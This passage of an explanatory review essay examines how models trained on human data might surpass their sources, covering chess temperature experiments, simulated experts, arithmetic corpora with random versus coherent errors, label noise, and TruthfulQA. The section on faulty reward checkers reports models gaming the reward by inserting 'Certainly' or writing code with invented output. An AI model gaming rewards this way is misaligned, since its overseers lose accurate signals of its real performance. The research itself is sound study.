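At a temperature of 0.001, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. At a temperature of 1, they did not exceed their limits, which is what Proposition 1 predicts. The model with a limit of 1500 did not exceed its limit at any temperature.

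To find which moves were behind the improvement, the researchers then took 100 games that the first model had played at the lowest temperature against the weakest Stockfish. For each move, they drew 100 alternatives at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. Lowering the temperature raised the model's chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. It also raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's preferred move from 22.6% to 29.6%. We would expect such uneven gains if weak players play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, and different players blunder in different ways.

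The vote is only approximate, because the temperature acts on characters rather than whole moves. Suppose 40% of players move the king's pawn to e4, 30% move a knight to f3 and 30% move a knight to c3. The notation for both knight moves begins with N, so the model writes N first and makes a knight move, although e4 is the most common single move. Language models also generate their answers piece by piece, so their most probable next word may not begin the most common answer.

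Zhang and colleagues also tested language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages, and found that lower temperatures improved the scores. This shows that randomness makes answers worse, but the test did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training text, so it doesn't show that the models surpassed them.

The researchers describe the effect as "just denoising of errors". They say it offers no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's reach, or that low temperatures produce new abstract reasoning. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims more broadly that learning to predict people is enough, in principle, to surpass them. The chess experiment supports this claim only where surpassing people means making fewer of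 their mistakes.

### Why the third model did not improve

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the strongest players' moves were not diverse enough. On their account, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, so removing the mistakes produces play at the 1500 level. The difference between players rated 1500 and 2000 is mostly knowledge that the weaker player lacks, rather than random mistakes.

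As evidence, the researchers measured how varied the players' moves were in positions with more than 100 recorded moves. They used entropy, which is zero if everyone makes the same move and highest if all legal moves are equally common. Average entropy fell as the rating limit rose from 1000 to 1300 and then to 1500. *Otter* (2026), a model that predicts human chess moves, supports part of this account, since its errors indicate that weaker players' moves vary more.

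The evidence is incomplete for two reasons. Most positions after move 16 occur only once in the data, so the measurement covers mainly openings and some early middlegames and endgames. Entropy also rises when players choose different good moves, and a vote among those moves removes no mistakes. *Otter*, for example, becomes slightly less accurate for players rated 2000 or above, which the paper attributes partly to their varied opening preparation.

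Another explanation is that a model of this size, playing without seeing the board, cannot reach a rating much above 1500, whatever it learns from. Both models that improved stopped at about that rating. Training a larger model on the same games would help distinguish between the explanations.

An earlier project gives some support to this second explanation. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, describes nine models that predict human moves, each trained on games by players at a single rating level between 1100 and 1900. They report that every version plays above the level of its training data, and compare the version for 1100-rated players to a committee that averages out individual mistakes. A Lichess page shows that version with a rating of 1582 during a slow game. If the version trained on 1900-rated players also surpasses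 them, players well above 1500 must still make individual mistakes that a vote can remove. Anderson and colleagues do not say how much each version improves on its training data.

Maia's predictions are also evidence that players share blunders. When a person makes a terrible mistake, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicts that exact move more than 25% of the time. In those cases the model ranked the blunder as the most likely move, so a majority vote would repeat it. In one position, the Maia models predict that players will make a tempting but wrong pawn move until they reach a rating of about 1500. A Lichess forum thread, *Maia public website*, quotes the team's reasoning that if blunders were purely random, the style of 1100-rated players would have been impossible to predict.

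The ratings therefore measure the gain from removing individual blunders minus the loss from repeating shared ones. Among weak chess players, the gain is much larger than the loss. Other groups may share more of their mistakes.

### Simulated experts in a fictional world

A chess vote works best when all the players have some idea of the right move. On most subjects a few people know the answer and the rest do not. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, study this case with simulated experts, and describe three ways in which a model can surpass everyone it learned from:

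- **Denoising:** the authors make different mistakes, which a vote removes.
- **Selection:** each author knows a different subject, and the model answers each question as the people who write about that subject would.
- **Generalization:** the model joins facts from several authors to answer a question that none of them could.

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, had described similar mechanisms under the names noise, specialization and interpolation.

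Abreu and colleagues needed facts that no model could have seen before, so they took a network of real facts from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, and replaced every name with an invented one. The result had about 25,000 people, places and other entities, linked by 54,500 facts such as who governs a place or who wrote a film. The researchers gave each simulated expert its own copy and made some of the facts in it false by replacing an entity with another of the same type, such as one country with another. They then generated short paragraphs from each copy. After training on these paragraphs, a model had to complete sentences about the true facts.

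In the denoising experiment, every expert was equally likely to write about any entity, and the researchers drew each expert's errors independently. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, a small language model (GPT-2) answered over 80% of the questions correctly. About 20 of the experts agreed on the true answer to a typical question, while the others gave many different wrong names. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

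This result confirms that a language model can extract a majority view from ordinary sentences. It can't show how often real authors make independent errors, because the researchers built that independence into the simulation. They acknowledge that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote will not always help.

### Selection: following whoever writes most

Shared misconceptions do less harm if the people who hold them write little about the topic. Training on text weights each author in proportion to how much they wrote. If lawyers write most of the passages about law, the model mostly learns lawyers' answers to legal questions, even though lawyers are a small minority of all authors.

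Abreu and colleagues state a condition for this in their Theorem 2.1. Let r_a(x) be the expected score of expert a's answer to question x, and g(a | x) the probability that a passage about x comes from a. A model that samples from the combined text of two experts, a and b, can outperform both only if

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0,

where E denotes the average over questions. The first bracket is a's advantage in accuracy on a question, and the second is a's advantage in how much of the text a wrote about it. The product is positive when the more accurate expert also wrote more.

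The proof starts with the model's expected score on question x, which is g(a | x)r_a(x) + g(b | x)r_b(x). Since the two probabilities add up to 1, the model's lead over a is g(b | x)(r_b(x) − r_a(x)), and its lead over b is g(a | x)(r_a(x) − r_b(x)). The model outperforms both experts only if each lead is positive on average. Adding the two leads gives the expression in the theorem, so that expression must also be positive.

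For example, on a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, a lawyer might get 90% of the legal questions and 30% of the medical ones right, and a doctor the reverse, so each would score 60% overall. If each wrote 80% of the text about their own field, the model scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. If each wrote half, it scores 60%, the same as they do. If each wrote only 20%, it scores 42%, worse than either of them.

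The 78% requires no change in temperature, because Proposition 1 no longer applies once authors contribute unequally. The theorem's condition is necessary but not sufficient. If one expert were better on every question and also wrote more about all of them, the expression would be positive, but the model would still do worse than that expert because it mixes in the other expert's answers.

In the selection experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 clusters that served as areas of expertise. A parameter α controlled how far the experts kept to what they knew. An expert who was right about a share s of a cluster wrote down each fact in it with probability

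αs + (1 − α).

With α = 0, experts would write equally often about clusters they knew nothing about and clusters they knew perfectly. The researchers tested values of α between 0.8 and 1, with experts who each knew either 1% or 10% of all the facts. Given enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate at both levels of knowledge, and accuracy rose steadily with α.

These settings require experts to write much less about clusters they don't know. At α = 0.8, an expert writes down every fact in a cluster they know perfectly (s = 1) but only 20% of the facts in a cluster they know nothing about (s = 0). At α = 1, an expert writes nothing about a cluster with s = 0.

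### How much more the experts must write

When non-experts share a misconception, a simple calculation shows how much experts have to write to outweigh it. Suppose a share q of all authors know the right answer and each writes m times as many passages about it as anyone else. If all the others give the same wrong answer, the right answer is more common only if qm > 1 − q, or

m > (1 − q)/q.

If the wrong answers are instead spread evenly over 20 alternatives, the right answer only has to beat one-twentieth of the other authors.

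| Authors who know the answer | m needed if the others share one wrong answer | m needed if their wrong answers are spread over 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | more than 9 | 1 is enough |
| 1% | more than 99 | about 5 |

In Abreu and colleagues' formula, an expert who knows a cluster perfectly writes about it 1/(1 − α) times as often as someone who knows nothing about it, or five times as often at α = 0.8. If each simulated author had known a cluster either perfectly or not at all, and those who didn't know it had all believed the same false facts, a majority vote would have been correct only if α exceeded about 0.89 when 10% of authors knew the cluster, or about 0.99 when 1% did. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) uses arithmetic problems to test how the structure of errors affects what a model learns.

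Real authors probably meet this requirement on many technical subjects, since people who know nothing about insects or water systems seldom write about them. Cunningham notes that this is why a language model answers questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about astrology like an astrologer. In 2023 he asked GPT-4 about the characteristics of people born under Virgo, and it listed them as facts. He expects similar problems with conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience, where the people who write most may know least. The Virgo question is a weak test because it can be read as asking what astrologers believe.

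A model could in principle learn to discount unreliable sources as well as infrequent ones. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 language models conflicting information from invented sources. The models favoured claims from governments and newspapers over claims from individuals and social media, but repeating a claim from a less credible source reversed the preference. These claims were in the models' input, not their training text, so the study is only indirect evidence that repetition can outweigh a source's credibility during training.

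### When the developer knows who wrote what

A developer who knows which rater produced each label can weight the raters during training. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, do this by assuming that a rater with expertise β gives the model's answer with probability β and otherwise guesses at random among K labels. The probability of a label y is then

βP(y) + (1 − β)/K,

where P(y) is the model's own probability for that label. Training estimates the model and every rater's β together, without any correct answers.

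The researchers tested the method on real crowd labels for three tasks, such as recognising personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. It beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points, in a comparison that included majority voting and the Dawid–Skene method. The test favoured methods that distinguish between raters, because the researchers kept only the raters who agreed most and least with the correct labels. As a check, they also used a fourth dataset with trained raters of similar quality, where weighting the raters should not help.

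Like Dawid and Skene's method, this one has no protection against an error that most raters share, because its formula treats mistakes as random guesses.

The quality of the whole group also matters. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) describes a related method that estimates the expertise of people demonstrating a task, on a scale from 0 to 1. When their true expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimates were off by less than 0.004. When everyone's expertise was between 0.05 and 0.15, the estimates were off by about 0.1 on most tasks, nearly as much as the expertise itself, and the method accepted more bad demonstrations as good. A second stage of training corrected most of these mistakes.

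A web corpus rarely includes reliable labels for each author's expertise. Developers can also change the balance of authors later by training a model on answers written by paid workers. Cunningham argues that this gives more weight to people who are mostly not experts and so might make the model worse at using specialist knowledge, but he gives no measurements of the effect.

### Generalization: joining facts from different experts

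Denoising and selection both require somebody to have written the right answer. Cunningham distinguishes between a model that beats the best single person across all questions and one that beats the best person on each question. Denoising and selection can produce the first, but the second requires something more, such as combining what different people know.

In a simple case of his algebraic example, one person knows that an apple, a pear and a plum weigh 300 g together and that the apple and the plum weigh 180 g, so the pear must weigh 120 g. Another person knows the total and that the apple and the pear weigh 250 g, so the plum must weigh 50 g. Neither can work out the weight of the apple, but anyone who has read both accounts can calculate that it weighs 130 g.

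Abreu and colleagues tested whether a language model would make such connections. One simulated expert might know who wrote a film, and another which award that writer had won, but nobody had connected the film with the award. The researchers trained a larger, one-billion-parameter model on paragraphs that stated the separate facts. They also gave it up to 80,000 examples of connected facts in which a single expert knew both parts, to teach it the form of the question.

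The model learned nearly all the separate facts but often failed to connect them. The table shows its accuracy on questions that needed facts from two experts.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shortcut based on which entities and relations occur together | 20% |
| Model trained on all 80,000 connected examples | 34% |
| Same, with the separate facts also phrased in several ways | 37% |
| Model that writes down the connecting entity before answering | over 60% |

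Accuracy rose steadily with the number of connected examples, but individual experts could supply only a limited number. Rephrasing the examples did not help.

Abreu and colleagues explain why a model might generalize by comparing two ways of answering the training questions. A model could memorize every connected example, or it could store only the individual facts and learn a general rule for joining them. The second way takes less storage if the connected examples outnumber the individual facts by enough to offset the storage the rule needs. A learner biased toward the simplest solution would then learn the rule, which also works for new combinations.

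The experiment had 80,000 connected examples, more than the 54,500 facts in the whole network. The theory predicts that an ideal learner that favors simplicity would have learned a general rule for joining facts, unless that rule was very complex. The real model's accuracy of 34% suggests that it learned to do this only partly.

Writing down the connecting entity makes the task easier because it splits the question in two. The model first names the film's writer and then looks up that writer's award. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalization back into selection, since at least one expert knew the answer to each part.

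The experts in this experiment never stated a false fact, so the results concern joining true facts, not correcting errors. Joining facts from unreliable sources could introduce errors. If a model recalled each of two facts correctly 80% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would have both right only 64% of the time.

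## Small models trained on right and wrong arithmetic

Abreu and colleagues designed the simulated experts in their denoising experiment to make independent errors. To test how much independence matters, researchers need two sets of training text with the same number of errors, scattered in one set and consistent in the other. Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, built such sets from mathematics problems and trained small language models on them. This is probably the most direct controlled test of the difference. Krestnikov later revised the preprint heavily, and the results below come from the revised version unless stated otherwise.

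### Two kinds of wrong solution

The main corpus has 5,000 problems, each appearing once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which gives 2x + 15. In the random-error version of the corpus, the wrong solution contains a plausible slip, such as 2x + 11. In the other version, every wrong solution to a problem of this type follows the same false rule, a(b + c) = ab + c, which here gives 2x + 5. These errors are coherent, meaning that anyone who knows the false rule can predict each wrong answer.

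The models had the same design as GPT-2, with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters. They learned to predict the solutions one character at a time.

Krestnikov expected the two corpora to have different effects because a model that predicts text well has, in effect, found a short description of it. A few rules describe all the correct solutions, but the model has to memorise random errors one by one. Coherent errors follow a false rule, which is about as short as the true one. On this reasoning, training should favour correct solutions over random errors but not over coherent ones.

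### The correct answer's share of the probability

For each test problem, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. He then calculated

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all the wrong solutions).

Half of the training solutions were correct, so a model that only reproduces the frequencies in its corpus has a share of 50%. The number of possible wrong answers makes no difference to this. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability s and divides the rest evenly among N wrong ones. Its average training penalty is

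−½ ln s − ½ ln((1 − s)/N) = −½ ln s − ½ ln(1 − s) + ½ ln N.

N appears only in the last term, which does not depend on s, so the penalty is lowest at s = ½ for any N. A share above 50% therefore means the model favours correct solutions more than their frequency alone would explain.

A share below 50% is harder to interpret. The model might favour the errors, or it might be too weak at mathematics to find the correct solution and so spread probability over wrong ones. Krestnikov estimated the second effect using models trained without false solutions, whose share should be 100%. In one check, the share was 99.7% for models with 86 million parameters but only 64.1% for those with 3.5 million.

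Researchers more often compare the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time and count how often the model gives the correct one a higher probability. This can mislead when there are many wrong answers. If the correct answer has a probability of 50% and ten wrong ones have 5% each, the correct answer is more probable in all ten comparisons, although the wrong answers together are just as probable. In Krestnikov's largest models on the main corpus, the correct solution was more probable in 87.4% of comparisons with random errors, but its share of the probability was 59.0%. In the smallest models, it was more probable in about 72% of comparisons, with a share of 18.6%.

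Splitting the errors among different wrong answers still helps low-temperature sampling pick the right one, just as it helped the chess models when players made different blunders. If a single wrong answer had 50% of the probability, the model would be as likely to give that answer as the right one.

### Random errors and one false rule

Krestnikov also used a second corpus in which each problem appears only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution. The table shows the correct solution's share.

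| Parameters | Random errors, main corpus | Random errors, second corpus | Coherent errors, second corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

Only the largest models preferred correct solutions over random errors on the main corpus, but on the second corpus the preference appeared in models as small as 12 million parameters. The task seems to be harder when the training text contains both a right and a wrong solution to the same problem.

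With coherent errors on the main corpus, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% across the four sizes. Part of the shortfall from 50% comes from the length of the answers. Solutions using the false rule were about 0.6 characters shorter on average, and a solution's probability is the product of its characters' probabilities, so every extra character lowers it. On problems where both solutions had the same length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

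The difference between the corpora was much larger when the models wrote their own solutions. Models with 86 million parameters solved 70.4% of the factoring problems when trained on text with random errors and 38.3% when trained on text with a false rule. For derivatives, they solved 79.5% and 56.5%, and for equations, 61.0% and 45.7%. Since the share on the main corpus was only nine points above neutral, much of this advantage probably came from probability being split among the different random errors.

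### Making the errors more common

Krestnikov next varied how often the false rule appeared, using the smallest models and the second corpus. A false rule allows only one wrong solution per problem, so splitting among wrong solutions cannot distort the pairwise comparison.

| Correct solutions in the training text | Comparisons won by the correct solution |
|---|---|
| 50% | 47.2% |
| 40% | 27.8% |
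| 30% | 14.7% |
| 20% | 9.6% |

The models preferred whichever rule was more common. The percentages show how often a model preferred a solution, so they exaggerate the change in probability. A model that gave the false solution a 60% probability on every problem would prefer it in 100% of comparisons.

Making random errors more common did much less damage. In a version of the main corpus with four random errors for each correct solution, the neutral share was 20%, but models with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a probability of 36.1%. The rest was split among an average of 8.2 possible wrong solutions per problem, or about 8% each. The correct solution won 76.3% of comparisons.

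### Errors with a pattern that a model can learn

In another experiment, Krestnikov made each wrong answer by adding an offset to the correct product of two numbers. A single digit from the problem determined which offset to use from a fixed table of ten. If that digit was 4 and the table listed 7 for it, the wrong answer was always 7 too high. The errors could look scattered because they varied from problem to problem, but a model that learned the table could predict them.

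This lowered the correct answer's share to about 43%, compared with 55–57% for random errors in models with 418 and 474 million parameters. When the offset depended on two or three digits, the models learned the pattern less well, and the share returned to about 50%. The share a consistent error gains therefore seems to depend on whether the model can detect the pattern.

The 43% does not show that the models preferred the false answers, because the correct answer was still more probable on average than any single wrong answer. In the models with 474 million parameters, the correct answer had about 65% of the probability it shared with the wrong answer from the table. Since the correct answer's overall share was 43%, the table's answer had about 23% and all other wrong answers together had about 34%. Krestnikov warns that the models may simply have been less confident in the correct answer,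 and that the two corpora contained different problems.

The experiments showed no clear trend of larger models learning such patterns better. The correct answer's probability relative to the table's answer stayed between 64% and 72% for models from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters.

### Larger models

For the larger models, Krestnikov used a new corpus of 500,000 texts and tested on problems not in it. Here the result depended on the model's design as well as its size. With random errors, models built like GPT-2 had a share of 45.5% at 86 million parameters and 48.5% at 202 million. At 413 million, two training runs gave 52.3% and 50.1%, which is inconclusive. Models with the newer Qwen3 design, at 418 million and 474 million parameters, had shares of 56.8% and 54.9% with random errors, and 50.2% and 49.9% with coherent errors.

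The contrast between random and coherent errors also appeared in models with 1.12, 2.16 and 3.08 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, and their training was short, with each processing less than half as much text as the corpus contains. The preference for the truth over random errors is small but real in these tests, and 86 million parameters is not a general threshold for it.

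### A withdrawn claim and an exception

In the first version of the preprint, Krestnikov claimed that a model's preference for the truth grows with the number of false rules. For each problem, he drew one false rule at random from a set of N. The correct solution won more comparisons as N rose, which seemed to fit the idea that more complicated falsehoods are harder to compress. He withdrew the claim after measuring the share of probability.

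| False rules | Comparisons won, first version | Share of probability, revised version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 77.6% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 82.8% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 84.8% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 88.3% | 38.7% |

The correct solution won more comparisons only because more wrong solutions shared the same probability. Text is harder to predict when the model must guess among N rules, but the term ½ ln N in the penalty above accounts for this difficulty, and that term doesn't push the model towards either side. Krestnikov now presents compression as one interpretation of his results rather than something the experiments measured.

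One result conflicts with the main finding. A separate series of experiments made the false system more complicated in four steps, starting with a single false rule. At that first step, the correct solution's share should have been about 50%, but it was between 55.6% and 63.0% at all four model sizes, so the models gave the correct solution more probability than the false one. Answer length cannot explain this, because the solutions were almost equally long. The more complicated false systems did no worse than the single rule. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 55.6% at the first step and between 51.3% and 52.6% at the others. A single false rule can therefore be weaker than the true one, perhaps because some rules are harder for a model to learn than others.

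### When a false rule meets contrary evidence

A false rule about the world eventually makes a wrong prediction, and the first version of the preprint tested whether this conflict helps a model reject the rule. Under the false rule a × b = a × (b − 1), ten boxes of five items contain 40 items, but the training text then recorded a count of 50. The models did not become more inclined towards correct solutions. Krestnikov attributes this to the mismatch being regular, so the models could learn it as one more rule. Even when the text gave a different excuse for each mismatch, the correct solution won only 48.2% of later comparisons.

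Building checks into the problems worked better. When a false result had consequences in another part of the same task, the correct solution won between 60.5% and 70.9% of comparisons, depending on model size. Krestnikov did not measure the share of probability in this experiment, so some of the gain may come from splitting.

It is uncertain how far these results apply outside formal mathematics. Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, either at random or consistently. With consistent replacements, the models showed no preference for the true version, as in the mathematics experiments. The test did not work with random replacements. Even models trained on unaltered paragraphs gave the true name only 1.7–5.6% of the probability, because the test compared it with an average of 2,764 false names.

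The work also has a single author and covers only the models' outputs. A model that assigns equal probability to a true and a false solution might still represent them differently internally, and these experiments cannot show whether it does.

### Research on wrong labels

Researchers had studied scattered and concentrated errors in image recognition long before. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) added 100 randomly labelled images of handwritten digits for every correctly labelled one. Some random labels were correct by chance, so of every 101 images of a given digit, about 11 had the correct label and about 10 had each of the nine wrong labels. The best network still recognised 91% of new images. A very small lead for the correct label was enough because the network only had to name the most probable digit.

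In a second experiment, Rolnick and colleagues used 20 noisy labels per correct one and gradually concentrated the errors on particular wrong digits. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the correct one. Like Krestnikov's results, this suggests that consistent errors reduce accuracy because they form a single wrong answer that competes with the correct one.

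Models also needed more correct labels when there were more random labels for each correct one. Reaching 90% accuracy took about 2,000 correct labels with 10 random ones for each, and 10,000 with 50 for each. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) later gave a mathematical result, but it covers only errors spread evenly over the wrong labels and leaves other patterns to future work.

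More recent experiments with language models mostly agree. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), small models that had learned to add numbers of up to 18 digits then trained on 19-digit sums. They still performed well when random numbers replaced up to 80% of the new answers. At a similar level of accuracy, training on a model's own answers did more harm than training on answers with random errors. The models' own mistakes were clustered, with the first wrong digit tending to be near the most significant end of the number.

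*Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that models learning from worked mathematics solutions tolerated up to 25% of those solutions being completely flawed, and that accuracy declined steadily above that share. The test does not separate random flaws from consistent ones, so it neither supports nor contradicts Krestnikov.

### Consistent errors in a reward

Krestnikov's models learned from text, but raters' judgements enter training as rewards. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of consistent errors in rewards. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, with a reward of 1 for each answer an automatic checker accepted and 0 for each it rejected, and built different faults into the checker. The table shows the models' accuracy after training.

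| Fault in the checker | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo3, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of the correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |

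Egashira and colleagues conclude that random faults mainly delay learning, although one model's drop from 93.5% to 80.0% is not trivial. Far more damage occurred when the checker consistently accepted certain wrong answers, because the models learned to produce whatever it accepted. When it accepted wrong answers containing "Certainly", the models added the word but most of their reasoning remained correct. When the word was "python", they wrote computer code and invented its output.

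Consistently rejecting correct answers did little harm because the models could switch to a different format and still get the reward. A shared rater error could therefore matter more when raters reward something they should not, such as a confident tone, than when they penalise something harmless that a model can avoid.

The checker's overall error rate poorly predicted how much its errors harmed the trained models. In one test, it accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low. Accepting wrong answers on only one side of the correct answer halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the trained models did worse, probably because every reward for a wrong answer now pushed them in the same direction.

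Using a perfect checker once every ten training steps largely repaired the milder faults. The researchers had to use it on every second step to prevent the collapse caused by "python". Both remedies depend on a source of correct verdicts other than the faulty checker. For majority errors in data collected from scientific papers, *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) names two such sources, physical knowledge and a record of where each value came from.

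## Common misconceptions in web text

Krestnikov's models could not tell whether a solution came from a reliable author. Web text offers more clues. People who repeat a popular falsehood usually outnumber those who correct it, but the two groups often write in different styles and on different sites. A model could learn the more common claim, or it could learn which kinds of writer tend to be right.

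### Questions with a popular wrong answer

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. The questions fall into 38 categories, including health, law and politics. They include what happens if you smash a mirror and whether coughing can stop a heart attack. An answer is true only if it is literally true of the real world, so "seven years of bad luck" is false. "No comment" counts as truthful because it asserts nothing false, so the researchers also recorded whether each answer was informative.

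"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that has a high probability in the training text. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123, which is 152,643. It had not learned multiplication well enough, and a better model would get this right. But when GPT-3 gave the false answer that cracking your knuckles may cause arthritis, it may have been predicting its training text accurately. A model that predicts text better could make this kind of error more often.

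The researchers tested draft questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380 without testing them. A model's score therefore measures its performance on deliberately difficult questions, not how often it repeats misconceptions in ordinary use.

### Scores in 2021 and since

The best model in the original study gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, and 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. A person with internet access scored 94% and 87% on the same two measures. Because this person could look up answers, the 94% does not measure how many people hold the misconceptions.

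Larger models generally did worse. The largest GPT-Neo/J model, for example, was 17% less truthful than one about 60 times smaller. Small models gained some of their advantage by giving uninformative answers, but larger models also did worse at choosing between ready-made answers, where a model cannot score by being evasive.

Lin and colleagues had selected questions that were difficult for the largest GPT-3 model, which could have produced the same trend. Two checks suggest that this was not the main reason. The trend also appeared in GPT-Neo/J, which they had not used to select the questions. Larger models also did better when the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia.

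These results are out of date. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 follow-up in which truthfulness rose again beyond a certain model size. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, after training on correct labels, classified 92% of TruthfulQA answers correctly as true or false. Classifying answers is easier than writing them, so this figure is not comparable with the original 58%. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) reports that people are now more likely than language models to believe such myths.

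Researchers have also found faults in the benchmark. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some reference answers are wrong or out of date. Joshi and colleagues note that many questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer, so a model can score well by being sceptical. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) addresses this type of problem in truthfulness tests generally. Its instructions for new test items call for false answers with exactly two negations and one hedge, so that sceptical wording no longer gives away the label.

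Many studies score TruthfulQA answers with a language model trained to judge them, and *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) found that this judge slightly overestimated truthfulness. The questions have been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on them along with the correct answers. If so, a high score would be weak evidence of how a model handles other misconceptions.

### The most common claim or a type of writer

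Joshi and colleagues propose the persona hypothesis as an alternative to the simplest account of what a model learns, which is that it gives the most frequent claim, true or not. They define a persona as a group of sources that share features such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. If sources that are right about medicine write like sources that are right about law, a model can learn to represent them as one group. It then infers from the context which group is probably writing and continues the text as that group would.

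The two accounts lead to different predictions about a belief such as learning styles, the idea that people learn best when teaching matches their preference for pictures or sound, for example. People surveyed for *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) gave this misconception a mean belief score of 85, compared with 71 for the power of subliminal advertising. Teachers, study advisers and companies that sell learning-style questionnaires are probably among those who repeat it online. The corrections probably come mostly from psychologists, science journalists and encyclopedias.

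Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 passages on the subject. Careful writers wrote 200 of them, of which 160 reject the belief. Other people wrote 800, of which 40 reject it. Only 200 of the 1,000 passages are right, so a model that follows frequency gives the correction a probability of 20%, and low-temperature sampling always produces the myth. Under the persona hypothesis, the probability depends on r, the probability the model assigns to the writer being careful:

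P(correction) = 0.8r + 0.05(1 − r).

| Probability that the writer is careful | Probability of the correction |
|---|---|
| 20%, their share of the passages | 20% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 72.5% |

Both accounts predict that the model will answer with the myth when the question gives no clue about the writer. If the question reads like part of a research review, r might rise above 60%, making the correction the more probable answer. Accurate authors don't need to have written most of the passages on the topic, as they did in the selection experiments, as long as the model can recognise them.

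This fails if writers who are careful about most subjects share the misconception. Many teachers write well and are right about most things, but some of them believe in learning styles. If careful writers rejected the belief only 30% of the time, a model would assign the correction a probability of only 30%, even if it assigned a probability of 100% to the writer being careful.

### Evidence for the persona hypothesis

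Joshi and colleagues first tested whether a model infers the type of writer before it answers. They gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, and trained a probe on its activations while it processed each question. The probe predicted whether the coming answer would be truthful with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) of about 65%, better than guessing. Its predictions improved as the model processed more of the question. This fits the hypothesis, but the probe could also have detected how difficult a question was or whether it contained a false assumption.

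In a second experiment, the researchers trained Alpaca further on either true or false answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The questions concern unrelated facts, so learning that blood type does not affect personality should not help with a question about the climate. They also tested the models on a separate set of misconceptions. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers.

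| Further training | TruthfulQA, automated judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Ordinary trivia | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |

Truthfulness also improved in categories left out of the training, and a quarter of the training questions produced the full effect. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the training switched the model to a truthful persona it had already learned, instead of teaching it each answer.

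Training on true answers raised TruthfulQA scores, but the evidence for a general improvement is weaker. On the other misconceptions, it added only five points, with a margin of error of about ten. Some of the gain on TruthfulQA could come from learning to say "no" to loaded questions. The trivia comparison does not rule this out, because ordinary trivia questions seldom contain false assumptions. Training on false answers did have a clear effect on both tests.

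The third experiment used simulated authors who wrote arithmetic equations. Each operator had two possible meanings, and the researchers randomly chose one as the true meaning. For example, if an operator truly meant addition, applying it to 3 and 2 gave 5, but authors who misunderstood it subtracted and wrote 1. In one version of the training text, some authors used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, and others at most 20%. In the other version, each author was right about some operators and wrong about others, so no group was generally truthful.

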